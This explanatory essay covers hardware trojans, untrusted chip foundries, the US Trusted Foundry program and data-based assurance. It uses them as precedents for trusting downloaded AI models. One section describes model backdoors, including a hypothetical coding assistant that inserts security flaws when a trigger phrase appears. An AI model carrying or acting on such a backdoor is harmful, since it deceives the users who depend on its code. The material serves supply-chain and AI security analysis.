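# Hardware trojans and trusted foundries as precedents for untrusted AI models

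## How chips are made and where tampering can enter

A hardware trojan is a hidden, malicious change made to a computer chip during its design or manufacture. Most of the worry is about foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Nearly every chip designer, including those who supply armed forces, now depends on a foundry, and few can watch what happens inside. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) dates the official alarm to 2005, when the US government named the untrusted foundry as the most significant weakness in its microelectronics supply. Anyone who downloads a neural network from a publisher they have no particular reason to trust faces a similar problem.

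"Untrusted" means that the buyer cannot rule out deliberate tampering, even if there is no evidence of it. Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues knew of no confirmed trojan outside the laboratory when they wrote *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (2023), a study for the German government's cybersecurity innovation agency. They also doubted that a company would announce one if it found one.

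### From requirements to a packaged chip

A chip begins as a list of requirements for what it must compute, how fast, and within what limits of power and area. Engineers turn the list into design code, written in a language such as Verilog or VHDL, that specifies how data moves between the chip's storage elements on each clock cycle. They rarely write all of it themselves. The OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* describes a trade in ready-made design blocks, called IP cores, that companies buy from one another and build into their own designs. A block might handle encryption or a network connection.

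Software then translates the code into a list of gates (elementary circuits that compute functions such as AND and NOT) and the connections between them. Another program assigns each gate a position on the silicon and routes the wires through layers of metal above the transistors. The result is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer, which the designer sends to the foundry as a file, usually in GDSII format. Some companies hire an outside design house to do all the work from code to layout.

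The foundry or a specialist supplier turns the layout into masks, which act as stencils for light. Machines coat a polished silicon wafer with light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it through a mask, and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. They also implant traces of other elements, called dopants, that determine how each patch of silicon conducts electricity. They repeat the cycle for every layer. The foundry or a separate packaging firm then saws the wafer into individual chips, encases them and tests them.

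Few chip designers own a factory because factories are so expensive. Trippel and colleagues cite an estimate of $15–20 billion for a leading-edge plant by 2020, which they consider prohibitive even for nation states. Design needs much less capital and accounts for about half of the industry's value added, according to figures the OECD cites. A company can therefore do well by designing chips and paying another company to make them.

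While the design is still a file, its owner can check each translation. Commercial tools compare the design code with the list of gates, and the list of gates with the layout, and try to prove that both versions behave alike. Sisejkovic and colleagues point out that where the code leaves the chip's behaviour undefined for some internal state, an attacker can insert a trojan and the proof may still succeed. Checking the finished chip is harder because these tools cannot read silicon, so anyone who wants to compare the chip with the layout must first reconstruct a layout from the chip.

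### Trigger, payload and opportunity

A trojan usually has two parts. The trigger is the condition that activates it, and the payload is what it then does. A trigger can be a particular input value, a count of clock cycles, a temperature, or a radio signal that an added antenna picks up. The payload might leak an encryption key, give an ordinary user an administrator's powers, wear the chip out early, or disable it. Some trojans have no trigger and run all the time, but routine tests can expose these more easily.

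An attacker needs to add very little circuitry to compromise a chip. *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (National Academies, 2019) describes malicious processors that researchers at the University of Illinois built. One attack, which gave full access to the computer at login, took 1,341 extra gates in a chip of 1,787,958 gates, or 0.08%.

The difference between a trojan and a bug is intent, which cannot be detected in the circuit itself. *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) states that "Defects can be modeled but intention cannot." *Design for Assurance* (2023) goes further and argues that there is no strict line between a trojan and a design flaw that tests rarely reach. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove that a supplier acted in bad faith, but less of one for a buyer, since either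 can cause the damage.

Sisejkovic and colleagues went through the production chain and scored each opportunity for tampering. They divide the attacker's effort by the freedom of the surroundings, and multiply that freedom by the attacker's access:

effort = level ÷ surroundings

impact = surroundings × access

"Level" is 1 for design code, 2 for gates, 3 for layout, 4 for a bare chip and 5 for a finished device. The score rises because an attacker has more to work out at each step. "Surroundings" is 1 in a trusted workplace and 2 in an untrusted one. "Access" is 2 for someone who can alter the design directly and 1 otherwise.

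| Who could tamper | What they handle | Example | Effort | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of the design's owner | Design code | Writes in a trojan by hand | 1 | 2 |
| Vendor of a bought-in block | Its own block | Sells a block with a trojan inside | 1 | 1 |
| Maker of the design software | List of gates | Software inserts a trojan automatically | 2 | 2 |
| Outside design house | Design code | Writes in a trojan by hand | 0.5 | 4 |
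| Foundry employee | Layout | Alters the drawing | 1.5 | 4 |
| Foundry employee | Chip in production | Changes the doping of existing transistors | 2 | 4 |
| Packaging firm | Bare chip | Adds an antenna as a trigger | 2 | 2 |
| Distributor | Finished device | Swaps good parts for infected ones | 2.5 | 2 |

Sisejkovic and colleagues conclude from these scores that outside design houses and foundries pose the greatest threat. The conclusion is plausible, but it is largely built into the formulas, which halve the effort and double the impact for any untrusted workplace. The score for bought-in blocks also looks too low. It assumes that a block's vendor cannot touch the rest of the design, but a block that encrypts data already has access to the encryption keys.

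According to Trippel and colleagues, an attacker at a foundry must find empty space for the extra gates, connect the payload to a wire that matters for security, and run wires between trigger and payload. Enlarging the chip would expose the attack, and moving existing circuitry could upset its timing and make the attacker miss a deadline that is usually about three months away. So the attacker looks for gaps in the existing layout. In one small test circuit of 3,296 cells, Shakya and colleagues found empty patches near the edges that averaged about 41 times the area of the smallest gate. Designers can crowd the layout in advance to use up the gaps. When Trippel and colleagues measured more than 60 layouts with such defences, some defences did nothing, and the effective ones still left tens to thousands of ways to fit in a known attack.

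Tampering also doesn't require the whole factory's cooperation. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who only replaces one standard cell, a small pre-drawn circuit from the foundry's own library, with another. A single employee with access to the files could do that, as could an outsider who intercepts the layout on its way to the foundry. The production line would then manufacture the altered version.

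The harder part is often knowing what to alter. To build a trojan that halts a radar's processor on command, an attacker must work out which circuit decodes instructions and where the chip will end up. Without that knowledge, an attacker can still attach a gate to a random wire and occasionally flip its value, but the damage is unpredictable and may never occur. Sisejkovic and colleagues therefore suspect that a serious attack would involve several parties along the supply chain: an insider who reveals the chip's purpose, a design house that adds the trojan, a packaging firm that mounts the antenna, and someone at the customer who puts the chip into the right aircraft.

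Tampering can also happen after a chip is finished. For a study that Germany's information security office commissioned, researchers hid additional chips under coils and capacitors on a laptop's main circuit board. According to idw's press notice on the study, *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024), the added chips were barely noticeable under a microscope or in X-ray images, although solder points and extra tracks could reveal them.

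### Three situations of distrust

A buyer's options for dealing with tampering depend on which parties the buyer distrusts and what the buyer has to compare the chip with. Shakya and colleagues list seven combinations of trusted and untrusted parties. Three situations cover most of the implications of these combinations.

In one of the three cases, only the foundry is untrusted. The designer wrote or checked the whole design and believes it is clean, so the layout can serve as a golden reference, a chip or layout known to be clean that is compared with a doubtful one. Any difference between the layout and the finished chip is suspect. Dorschel and colleagues assume this case, which is the most favourable of the three. Accreditation, the official approval of a supplier's people, premises and procedures, is also most obviously useful here, because the buyer has only one party to vet.

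In another case, some of the design blocks are untrusted, and the trojan may be in the design before the foundry receives it. Comparing the chip with its layout won't reveal such a trojan, because the layout contains it too. Shakya and colleagues note that most blocks arrive encrypted or as finished geometry, so the designer can feed them inputs and watch the outputs but can't look inside. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) describes a stealthy trojan from an untrusted vendor as extremely difficult, if not impossible, to detect by traditional tests. Many designers face both risks because they buy blocks from one untrusted party and have their chips made by another.

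The worst case for the buyer is the off-the-shelf chip. One maker, or several whom the buyer never meets, controls everything, and the buyer does not have the design. *COVERT* (2026), a paper on such chips, observes that existing detection methods need a clean reference, access to the design, or the chance to modify the design to make checking easier. This buyer has none of these. For parts with little documentation, Sisejkovic and colleagues mention the idea of buying two units of the same chip and comparing their outputs. This could expose a trojan that is in only some units, but if the maker put the same trojan into every unit, the outputs will match.

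### Why ordinary tests miss a trojan

The tests that every chip goes through before sale are designed to find manufacturing faults, such as a wire stuck permanently at 0 or 1, rather than tampering. The National Academies report that automatic equipment can test millions of transistors a second, but only for deviations from a narrow set of specifications. Their report distinguishes a "reliable" part, which works as designed, from an "assured" one, which has verified functions and no extra ones. Factory tests help establish reliability, but assurance requires someone to search for behaviour that the specifications don't cover.

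Testers can't practically find a well-hidden trojan by trying inputs blindly. Suppose a trojan activates only when one exact 64-bit value appears at the chip's inputs. There are 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 1.84 × 10¹⁹, so a tester trying a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all, and would take about 292 years on average to find the right one. Each additional bit doubles the time but requires only a little more circuitry from the attacker.

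Attackers can hide a trojan from random testing with fewer than 64 bits. Shakya and colleagues built a public collection of trojans for researchers to practise on, and one of them, in a network controller, waits for a pattern on just 16 wires. If each wire were equally likely to be 0 or 1, the pattern would come up on average once in 65,536 tries. The actual probability is 6.4 × 10⁻²³, as if each wire independently held the required value only about 4% of the time. At a billion random tries a second, the expected wait is roughly 490,000 years. Another trojan in the collection has a trigger probability of 1.59 × 10⁻⁷, and random testing at the same rate would be expected to set it off within milliseconds, so random testing does catch careless attackers. A designer who has the list of gates can also aim tests at the rarely active wires, but a buyer of off-the-shelf chips cannot.

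Even a test that happens to activate the trigger may miss the trojan, because the payload can send data out by radio while every output stays correct. This is partly why researchers also measure side channels, which are physical by-products of computation such as power draw, timing and electromagnetic emission. A trojan's extra gates draw extra current, which a comparison with a golden chip might reveal even if no one finds the trigger.

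Process variation, the natural physical difference between chips made from one layout, makes trojans hard to detect from power draw. Transistor dimensions and doping differ slightly from chip to chip, so power draw does too, and this variation can hide a trojan of a few gates. A detection threshold low enough to catch such a trojan would also reject clean chips. Golden chips, the known-clean chips used for comparison, are also scarce. Confirming that a chip from an untrusted foundry is clean requires stripping it layer by layer under a microscope, which can take months, normally destroys the chip, and doesn't prove that the next chip off the line is clean.

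### Weights, backdoors and signatures

A neural network is a large calculation whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights, rather than engineers choosing them one by one. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Large language models have billions of weights. A model has "open weights" if its publisher lets anyone download them and run the model on their own machines.

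A model backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a network and that appears only when a trigger is present. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs until a request contains a certain phrase, and then insert a security flaw. The hardware terms "trigger" and "payload" apply unchanged, and so does the arithmetic of counting possible triggers. Five words in a row from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10²⁵ combinations, more than 500,000 times the number of 64-bit values.

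Someone who downloads such a model is in much the same position as someone who buys an off-the-shelf chip. One publisher chose the data, ran the training and released the result. The downloader can read every weight exactly, which no chip buyer can do with transistors, but has nothing like a chip's layout to compare them with, because nobody separately specified what each weight should be.

Publishers can attach a digital signature to a model file. The publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since the holder of the secret key signed it. This helps against someone who swaps the file on a download site, much as sealed packaging helps against a distributor who swaps chips. It does not protect against the publisher, because if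 a backdoor was added during training, the publisher signed a file that already contained it, and the check will still pass.

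## The US Trusted Foundry program

Since 2004, the US Department of Defense has bought custom chips through its Trusted Foundry program, based on the idea that a buyer who cannot check a chip can still choose who makes it. Officials vet a manufacturer's staff, premises and procedures, and the government pays for the right to have its designs made there. The program began with one company, IBM, and later expanded to include dozens of others that design, make, package or test chips.

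### Why the Pentagon rented a factory

In the decade before the program, the Pentagon got most of its classified chips from dedicated government facilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) ran one, and Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory, ran another. By the time of the Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), the NSA's factory had fallen too far behind to meet this need. The board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, considered it prohibitively expensive to keep the factory near the state of the art. Sandia's factory could not supply the variety or volume the armed forces needed.

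The Pentagon had little influence over commercial manufacturers. Its share of the chip market had fallen from 7% in the 1970s to 1 or 2%. A full-scale factory for the next generation of chips cost nearly $3 billion, and one set of masks for the newest designs cost more than $1 million. A phone company could spread such costs over millions of chips, but a radar maker could not. The board expected 59 factories worldwide to be using the newest size of wafer by the end of 2005, with only 16 of them in the United States. Most of the US factories made a single kind of product, such as memory. The board counted one that could certainly make trusted chips for the Pentagon and at most two others that might.

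In October 2003, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz ordered a strategy for trusted chips. The Pentagon and the NSA signed a contract with IBM the following year. IBM was the only US-based company that could meet their needs at the leading edge, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak 2015), testimony to Congress from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The NSA set up a Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO) to manage the contract and open it to the rest of the government.

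The government could renew the contract each year, for a total of up to ten years. Under its "take or pay" terms, the government paid a fixed annual sum for a set amount of prototype runs, production runs and licensed design blocks. It could trade one for another during the year, but lost whatever it had not used by the end. IBM would typically keep each manufacturing process available for ten years, and had to give two years' notice before retiring one so that customers could place a final order. These terms gave the Pentagon a place in IBM's production schedule and IBM a guaranteed income from orders that were otherwise too small to be attractive.

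### The claim that testing comes too late

The Defense Science Board called the IBM contract a good start and gave the main argument for vetting the maker rather than inspecting the product. "Trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication," it wrote. The Pentagon could not rely on electrical testing or reverse engineering to find unwanted changes. Besides added circuits, the board worried that a foundry could slightly shift its process settings or the spacing of the wires, which would make the chips wear out early.

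The evidence for this claim is thin. The board cites one briefing, by Randy Goodall of the industry research consortium SEMATECH, and reprints one slide from it. Goodall thought that non-destructive tests were unlikely to verify a foreign-made chip. He said that finding tampering from a chip's signals was "probably" in the same class as the travelling salesman problem, which no known method can solve quickly in all large cases. A scan with sound or high-energy photons would have to pick out individual devices through the packaging and the chip's upper layers, and removing the package would help only a little. He also suggested comparing the cost of inspection with the cost of building or upgrading a small factory.

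These are reasonable worries, but they support a weaker claim than the board's. A problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in many others, and some published trojans have triggers that random inputs would hit within milliseconds. The slide also covers only tests that leave the chip intact, while the board also dismissed reverse engineering, in which an analyst strips the chip and photographs each layer. Still, Goodall had no test that could show a chip was free of trojans, so trying to control the factory was sensible in 2005.

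The board did not expect a trusted foundry to be enough. The program protected only the steps inside the foundry, but the board rated design and mask making as very high risk because people at those stages work directly with the design files. It recommended managing the risk because avoiding it altogether would cost too much. It also wanted research into chips that are easier to check and ways of hiding a chip's function from an untrusted foundry. One member, Thomas Hartwick, dissented in part. He supported the trusted foundry but saw no reason for the Pentagon to subsidise an industry that was "healthy, robust and very profitable."

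### What accreditation examines

In 2006 the Pentagon widened the program to include companies with older technology. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency that also produces replacements for obsolete chips, agreed on accreditation criteria with other organisations and began accrediting suppliers. DMEA now also oversees TAPO.

The Trusted Access Program Office's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence that officials gain "by assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a critical part. An accredited supplier has four duties:

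- to keep an assured chain of custody for every chip, classified or not;
- to make sure that no reasonable threat could interrupt supply;
- to prevent deliberate or accidental changes to the chips;
- to protect the chips from reverse engineering and from anyone probing for weaknesses.

DMEA accredits foundries, design houses, mask makers, packaging firms, test companies and brokers. To qualify, a company must obtain security clearances for its premises and the staff involved. At IBM, the clearances went no higher than Secret, the middle of the three main US levels. Highly automated plants need fewer cleared staff because fewer people handle the wafers.

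A commercial foundry has to decide how much of its ordinary business to apply these controls to. NCMS's *Optimization of Microelectronics for Improved Maintenance and Sustainment* describes a project to start one foundry on the path to accreditation. The participants first work out which departments, workers and processes an assessment would cover. They then review the whole business to find the least intrusive security that meets the requirements. The project also includes secure handling of design data on its way to the factory.

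None of this involves examining the circuit. *Foundry Flow*, from the Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO), describes a process in which the customer does all the design work, submits a finished layout, and typically receives prototypes that are "functionally untested." TAPO can arrange some testing, but the customer is largely responsible for finding out whether the chip works.

Custody records can show who handled a wafer and when, but not whether the pattern on it matches the layout. If a cleared employee swapped one standard cell for another in the design file, as in the attack that Dorschel and colleagues consider, every chip made from that file would carry the change, and the paperwork could still be in order. Accrediting the foundry also doesn't protect against a trojan in a third-party design block.

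### The duty to use accredited suppliers

In 2005 the Defense Science Board published a draft purchasing rule requiring custom digital chips to come from a trusted foundry in the United States. In November 2012 the Department of Defense issued a similar requirement in DoD Instruction 5200.44, which told its programs to use DMEA-accredited suppliers for chips designed, manufactured or tailored for a specific military use. The requirement applies only to "applicable systems". The department's *Report on Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014) quotes a Senate committee's description of these as national security systems, systems in the highest category of importance to military missions, and other critical military and intelligence systems.

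Most of the chips the Pentagon buys fall outside the 2012 rule. The Defense Science Board thought the Pentagon's total demand might be $3.6 billion or more in 2004, including the chips in ordinary office computers. It put custom chips at $300–400 million, or 8 to 11% of $3.6 billion. That figure is a guess based on custom chips' share of worldwide sales, about 9%, and the board thought it was probably too high. The rule would cover even less, since it leaves out custom chips in less critical systems.

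The board had a reason to worry less about off-the-shelf parts. An attack is harder to target if the manufacturer doesn't know which units will end up in a weapon. The board admitted that this protection was only partial, and it fails if the manufacturer is willing to put the same trojan in every unit.

The draft rule also exempted field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), standard chips that the buyer configures after manufacture. This exemption is harder to reconcile with the rest of the board's report, which describes programmable chips as difficult to validate and therefore more exposed to undetected tampering. One argument for the exemption is that the buyer loads the sensitive design at a military laboratory or a contractor's site, so the foundry never sees it.

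The Department of Defense issued the current version of the instruction, *DoDI 5200.44* (2024), in February 2024, and TAPO still quotes the clause on custom chips. *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the NSA published new guidance on such chips in August 2026. According to the chip company Rambus, the NSA tells programs in this guidance to use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and then explains how to assess the risks in steps that accreditation does not cover.

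Another instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5200.50* (2025), lets officials provide access to trusted chips through accredited suppliers "where appropriate", or through long-term contracts that DMEA signs for the whole department.

### One supplier, then a new owner

By August 2014 DMEA's list had grown to 64 accredited suppliers. Only 15 of them besides IBM could manufacture chips, and only IBM had the leading-edge technology that the Pentagon needed. Industry officials told the GAO that customers made minimal use of the others, mainly for that reason. The GAO defined "leading edge" generously, as anything with features of 90 nanometres or smaller, which had been the newest commercial process when the program began ten years earlier.

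In October 2014, IBM announced plans to transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with owners in Abu Dhabi. The sale went through in July 2015. The Pentagon had designed the program for American-owned factories in the United States, with a possible exception for trusted allies. Because the Pentagon's confidence had depended on who made the chips, the sale put the supplier's status in doubt even though it did not change the machines or the chips already made.

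Mak told Congress that the Pentagon had no near-term alternative to IBM's former foundry services. The GAO thought the Pentagon had planned for malicious content getting into chips and secrets getting out, but had neglected the danger of relying on one company. The criticism is fair, since the Defense Science Board had warned in 2005 that foundry contracts were a temporary measure. But the Pentagon could not easily have added a second supplier like IBM. The board had found very few US factories that could qualify, and the Pentagon, with 1 or 2% of the market, was unlikely to persuade anyone to build another.

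The GAO considered several long-term options, including a government-owned factory, better verification and other ways of dividing up manufacture, and noted that all of them carried risks. The NSA had already had a factory of its own that failed to keep up, and in 2017 the Defense Science Board advised against a government-owned foundry. A leading-edge plant costs $15–20 billion, which is roughly 40 to 65 years of the Pentagon's purchases of custom chips at the spending rate that the board estimated for 2004. That excludes the cost of running the plant and replacing its equipment.

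### GlobalFoundries and Intel

The Pentagon kept using the factories under their new owner, GlobalFoundries. In September 2023 it signed a ten-year contract with the company worth up to $3.1 billion (GlobalFoundries, 2023). The US plants that serve the contract hold Category 1A accreditation, the highest level. The Pentagon is not committed to spending the full amount, and the first award was $17.3 million. HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts, lists a one-year order for custom chips from April 2026, worth up to $26.5 million. The work takes place at a former IBM plant in Essex Junction, Vermont.

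DMEA's accreditation reached GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process in 2023. Such figures once described the size of a chip's features but now mostly name generations of technology. When the program began, its 90-nanometre process was the commercial state of the art. By the end of 2023, phones with 3-nanometre processors were on sale, so the trusted process was several generations behind. The lag matters less for many weapons because, as the Defense Science Board observed, the chips designed into a complex military system are often mainstream or obsolete by the time it goes into production. It matters most in research and in new systems that depend on fast signal processing.

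To catch up, the Pentagon turned to Intel, which is American-owned and develops its own leading-edge processes. In 2021 the Pentagon started a prototype program called Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial (RAMP-C). Intel first prepared design tools and ready-made circuit blocks for its new 18A process. It then brought in commercial and military customers, and helped defence contractors make and test early versions of their products. *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* (James, 2026) reports that the program paid Nvidia and other companies to run test chips. Intel announced the program's completion in July 2026. The announcement describes working prototypes and readiness for volume production, but does not describe any military chip already in volume production.

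Secure Enclave, a $3 billion program that the Pentagon oversees, is responsible for volume production. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) describes its aim as creating the capacity to manufacture advanced chips for the military's specific needs. James reports that Congress directed that the money come from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking in the United States.

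The plan depends on commercial customers. If they fill the factory, their orders pay for each new generation of equipment, and the Pentagon can have its small batches made on the same lines. So far there have been few. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Intel signed its first outside customer for 18A only in November 2026, five years after RAMP-C began. The company did not name the customer. Unless others follow, the Pentagon will again depend on a manufacturer whose foundry business may not pay for itself.

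The US government has also become more willing to support the industry directly, which Hartwick had opposed. According to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to operate two Japan-funded fabs in New York* (2026), it will take a stake of about 4% in GlobalFoundries. The company will run two new factories in Malta, New York, for which Japan will provide up to $21 billion under a trade agreement.

### Rapid Assured Access

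DMEA is now trying to spread its orders among more foundries. In March 2026 it asked manufacturers for information about a proposed set of contracts, *Rapid Assured Access (R2A)* (Defense Microelectronics Activity, 2026). TAPO would negotiate terms and prices with each foundry once, and military programs and their contractors could then order without renegotiating. DMEA wanted speed, extra capacity in wartime, and access for projects of any size or classification. It asked for 12 months' notice before a foundry discontinued a process, half the notice IBM agreed to in 2004.

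One of the questions the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) put to manufacturers, prefaced with "While not required," was whether they could offer an accredited production route for designs up to the Secret level. The formal solicitation followed that summer. GovCon Wire's *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle* reports a ceiling of $500 million, which all the winners would share. Bidders must run working foundries in the continental United States and offer several generations of technology. DMEA later extended the deadline for offers to 6 August.

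If the final contracts keep to the March position, a foundry will be able to join based on its location and capacity, without accreditation. Military programs under Instruction 5200.44 would still need an accredited supplier or a waiver for their custom chips. Other programs could use an unaccredited American factory, on the assumption that a domestic company is a smaller risk than a foreign one. That may well be true, but relying on it is a much weaker check than requiring clearances and custody records.

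### The case for a vetted maker

The best argument for the program is the need to keep designs secret. The layout of a custom chip can reveal how a radar processes its signals or how a radio encrypts its traffic. A foundry could copy the design file for a foreign government and still deliver flawless chips. Inspecting the chips would not reveal the theft or undo it, so a better test for trojans cannot replace a cleared factory for classified designs.

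Secrecy also makes tampering harder. Limiting access to the design to a few cleared people keeps most potential attackers from learning the chip's purpose and destination, which they would need to know for a targeted attack.

Defenders of the program also argue that it helps secure the supply of chips. Commercial manufacturers move quickly from one generation to the next, while armed forces keep weapons for decades and order few chips for each. TAPO guarantees these small customers access to production and lets several prototypes share one wafer, which divides the cost. The Defense Science Board feared that a foreign government might one day refuse to export critical chips, or that foreign factories could not increase production quickly enough in a war. A domestic contract reduces both risks. However, a contract could require IBM to give notice before it retired a process but could not keep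 it in the business, as the sale of its factories showed.

The benefit against tampering is the hardest to judge. Clearances reduce the number of people with an opportunity to tamper, and custody records give investigators somewhere to start. The scores of Sisejkovic and colleagues favour a trusted foundry, but they assumed that advantage in their formulas rather than measuring it. No trojan has been confirmed outside the laboratory, so nobody can estimate how many attacks accreditation has prevented. Evidence about a particular batch has to come from the factory's measurements or from the chips themselves.

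## From vetted people to manufacturing data

Quantifiable assurance is the US Department of Defense's plan to order chips from ordinary commercial foundries and use the records those foundries already keep to look for signs of tampering. The military would get newer technology than accredited suppliers offer, and the foundries would not need classified premises or staff with security clearances.

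The plan was ambitious at first. The Trusted and Assured Microelectronics Program's *DDQA Workshop*, a set of slides from August 2020, proposed a "zero-trust" system, in which the buyer takes no supplier's honesty for granted. Pentagon officials wanted data that would "prove and measure" a chip's confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means nobody has seen the design without permission. Integrity means the chip works as intended and contains no known vulnerabilities, whether planted or not.

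By 2022 a congressional committee was more enthusiastic about using manufacturing data than the Pentagon was. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) reprints the committee's argument that commercial companies already used such data to control quality and protect their designs, and that the method was evidently affordable because they made millions of chips a day. The Pentagon had told its inspector general that it could not plan a transition until someone had proved the new method at least as protective as the Trusted Foundry. The committee called this "an insurmountable hurdle" because no security model is easy to prove. The demand was also lopsided, since nobody had proved how well the Trusted Foundry prevents tampering.

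The committee ordered an independent review from the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman. She assembled 27 experts from government, defence contractors, chip companies and universities, and they reported in August 2023.

### What a factory's records could reveal

A foundry measures its own work constantly because small deviations ruin chips. Under quantifiable assurance, independent analysts would search the same measurements for signs of tampering.

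One sign is an unexplained delay. A batch of wafers passes through a series of machines, and in an automated plant software records when it enters and leaves each one. If a batch sat for a day between two steps, someone may have had time to tamper with it. Another sign is overproduction. If a customer orders 25 wafers and the records show that 27 went through the first machine, the foundry may have started two spares in case of breakage, or someone may have made extra chips to sell or study. The scrap records would help determine which happened.

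Analysts could also check whether the foundry treated one customer's batch differently from the others, for example by shifting its process settings, as the Defense Science Board feared.

None of these signs proves tampering. A broken machine can also delay a batch, so analysts need the maintenance log too, and someone has to decide how long a delay must be before it is investigated. Coleman reports that the Pentagon had not yet worked out what to do when the data looked suspicious. Acting on a suspicion after the chips are finished could be expensive and delay the weapon they are for.

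Production records are also of little use against an attacker who alters the layout before production starts. If an employee replaces one standard cell in the layout file, every machine still does its normal work in the normal time on the right number of wafers. To detect the change, analysts would have to compare the file the designer sent with the one the foundry used to make its masks, which only the foundry can provide.

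The larger difficulty is that the maker keeps the records. One dishonest employee would struggle to falsify matching entries from dozens of machines, so the method should work fairly well against a lone insider or an intruder. But a company that wanted to deceive its customer could edit all the records. Quantifiable assurance falls short of "zero trust" because the buyer, who no longer has to trust each worker, still has to trust whoever controls the data.

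### A GPS chip that no accredited supplier could make

The plan grew out of a problem with satellite navigation. Enemies can easily jam ordinary GPS signals or imitate them to mislead a receiver, so the US armed forces use a stronger, encrypted signal called M-code. The Military GPS User Equipment (MGUE) program needed a small, low-power custom chip to receive it.

No accredited supplier offered the manufacturing technology that the chip required. Neither did any supplier that complied with the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules that restrict foreign access to military technology. The program and its contractors looked for another design or a relaxed requirement that would solve the problem, but found none. Instruction 5200.44 still required an accredited supplier, and the Pentagon's acquisition office refused to make an exception.

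The program's managers then wrote an analysis of the threats to the chip and the protections that could replace accreditation. They consulted several government bodies, including Sandia National Laboratories. The acquisition office accepted this version and cited it as a pilot for the whole department. More than 80% of the approach overlaps with the Pentagon's later draft rules for the lowest level of quantifiable assurance.

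The managers kept the military features out of the factory to satisfy the export rules. They argued that ITAR should not cover a chip whose military functions were loaded after manufacture and could not be discovered before then. The government published a clarification of the rules in 2019, and the State Department ruled that the chips were not subject to ITAR as manufactured. Withholding the military features also protects the design, because the foundry cannot leak them.

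The program invited bids in December 2019, after more than two years of work on access alone. An alternative, GlobalFoundries' 14-nanometre process, received accreditation in March 2023.

MGUE showed that a determined program could get permission to use a commercial foundry, but it did not show that the resulting chips would be clean. In August 2023 the chip was still in design and verification, so there were no production records to examine. Coleman's conclusion from MGUE that commercial foundries can meet the Pentagon's requirements is therefore too strong.

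The program also had trouble getting complete design data. It required its contractors to supply all design information and share it with the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a network of government laboratories that examine hardware and software. But confidentiality agreements and licences kept some critical bought-in blocks out of the files, which limited the laboratories' ability to rebuild the design and check it independently.

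### Three designs in the RAMP pilot

The Pentagon tested the method more directly in Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP), which is separate from RAMP-C. Microsoft led RAMP and provided a cloud system in which contractors could design chips and hand over their data. The pilot covered three designs: a BAE microprocessor for use in space, a BAE chip that mixes analogue and digital circuits, and a Raytheon digital transceiver built as a chiplet, a small chip that shares a package with others. Intel manufactured two and GlobalFoundries the third.

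Work began in November 2021. The teams sent their layouts to the foundries in December 2022, and the wafers were ready by May 2023. Both design teams and both foundries delivered the data the government asked for.

Nearly all of this data already existed, except for country of origin, which nobody had been recording. This supports the committee's view that the method would not require companies to change how they work. However, the companies had never compiled the data for an outsider. Staff assembled the reports by hand, formats differed between companies, and reviewers had to search an enormous volume of material for what Coleman calls "small needles in large haystacks".

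Coleman reports that the reviewers found inconsistencies, gaps in the design data and vulnerabilities that had previously escaped detection, but does not describe them or say whether any looked deliberate. The reviewers mostly examined one kind of record at a time, and the panel expected more from comparing different kinds. For example, an analyst could compare the map of where each block sits on the chip with the list of verified bought-in blocks to find any that had no verification file. Doing this by hand is very difficult, so the panel wanted software for it.

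Secrecy was the main obstacle to getting the data, and it mattered to other companies as well as the foundries. Licences for bought-in blocks restricted some files to named individuals. Some makers of design software required a confidentiality agreement before anyone could see their tools' output, which reviewers need to check a design. Oberg (2024), in *How greater transparency from IP Vendors can enhance national security*, complains that vendors often supply blocks with no security evidence. In that case, even a willing vendor may have nothing to share.

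RAMP's participants had joined a partnership with the Pentagon and did not have to supply data. They are probably more cooperative than the average supplier, and the panel doubted that their way of sharing data would work on a larger scale. A foundry that sells mostly to commercial customers has little reason to share its process records, which are among its most valuable secrets.

The pilot leaves the main question unanswered. By August 2023, its reviewers had nearly finished with the design data but were still working on the manufacturing data, the original point of the plan. The pilot did not cover packaging, and it tested only the requirements for the lowest level of assurance. Coleman reports no trial in which analysts had to find a planted trojan in the records, so there is no detection rate. Few people were available to run such a trial, since the Pentagon's pilot programs together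 had the equivalent of fewer than four full-time staff.

### Where the 2023 panel saw the risk

The panel assessed the Trusted Foundry more bluntly than the Pentagon had in anything it published. It found that the program mainly protects secrets and, on integrity, "assumes but does not verify" that good commercial practice is enough. Coleman writes that it is reasonable to assume, but impossible to prove, that cleared staff have not sabotaged the process.

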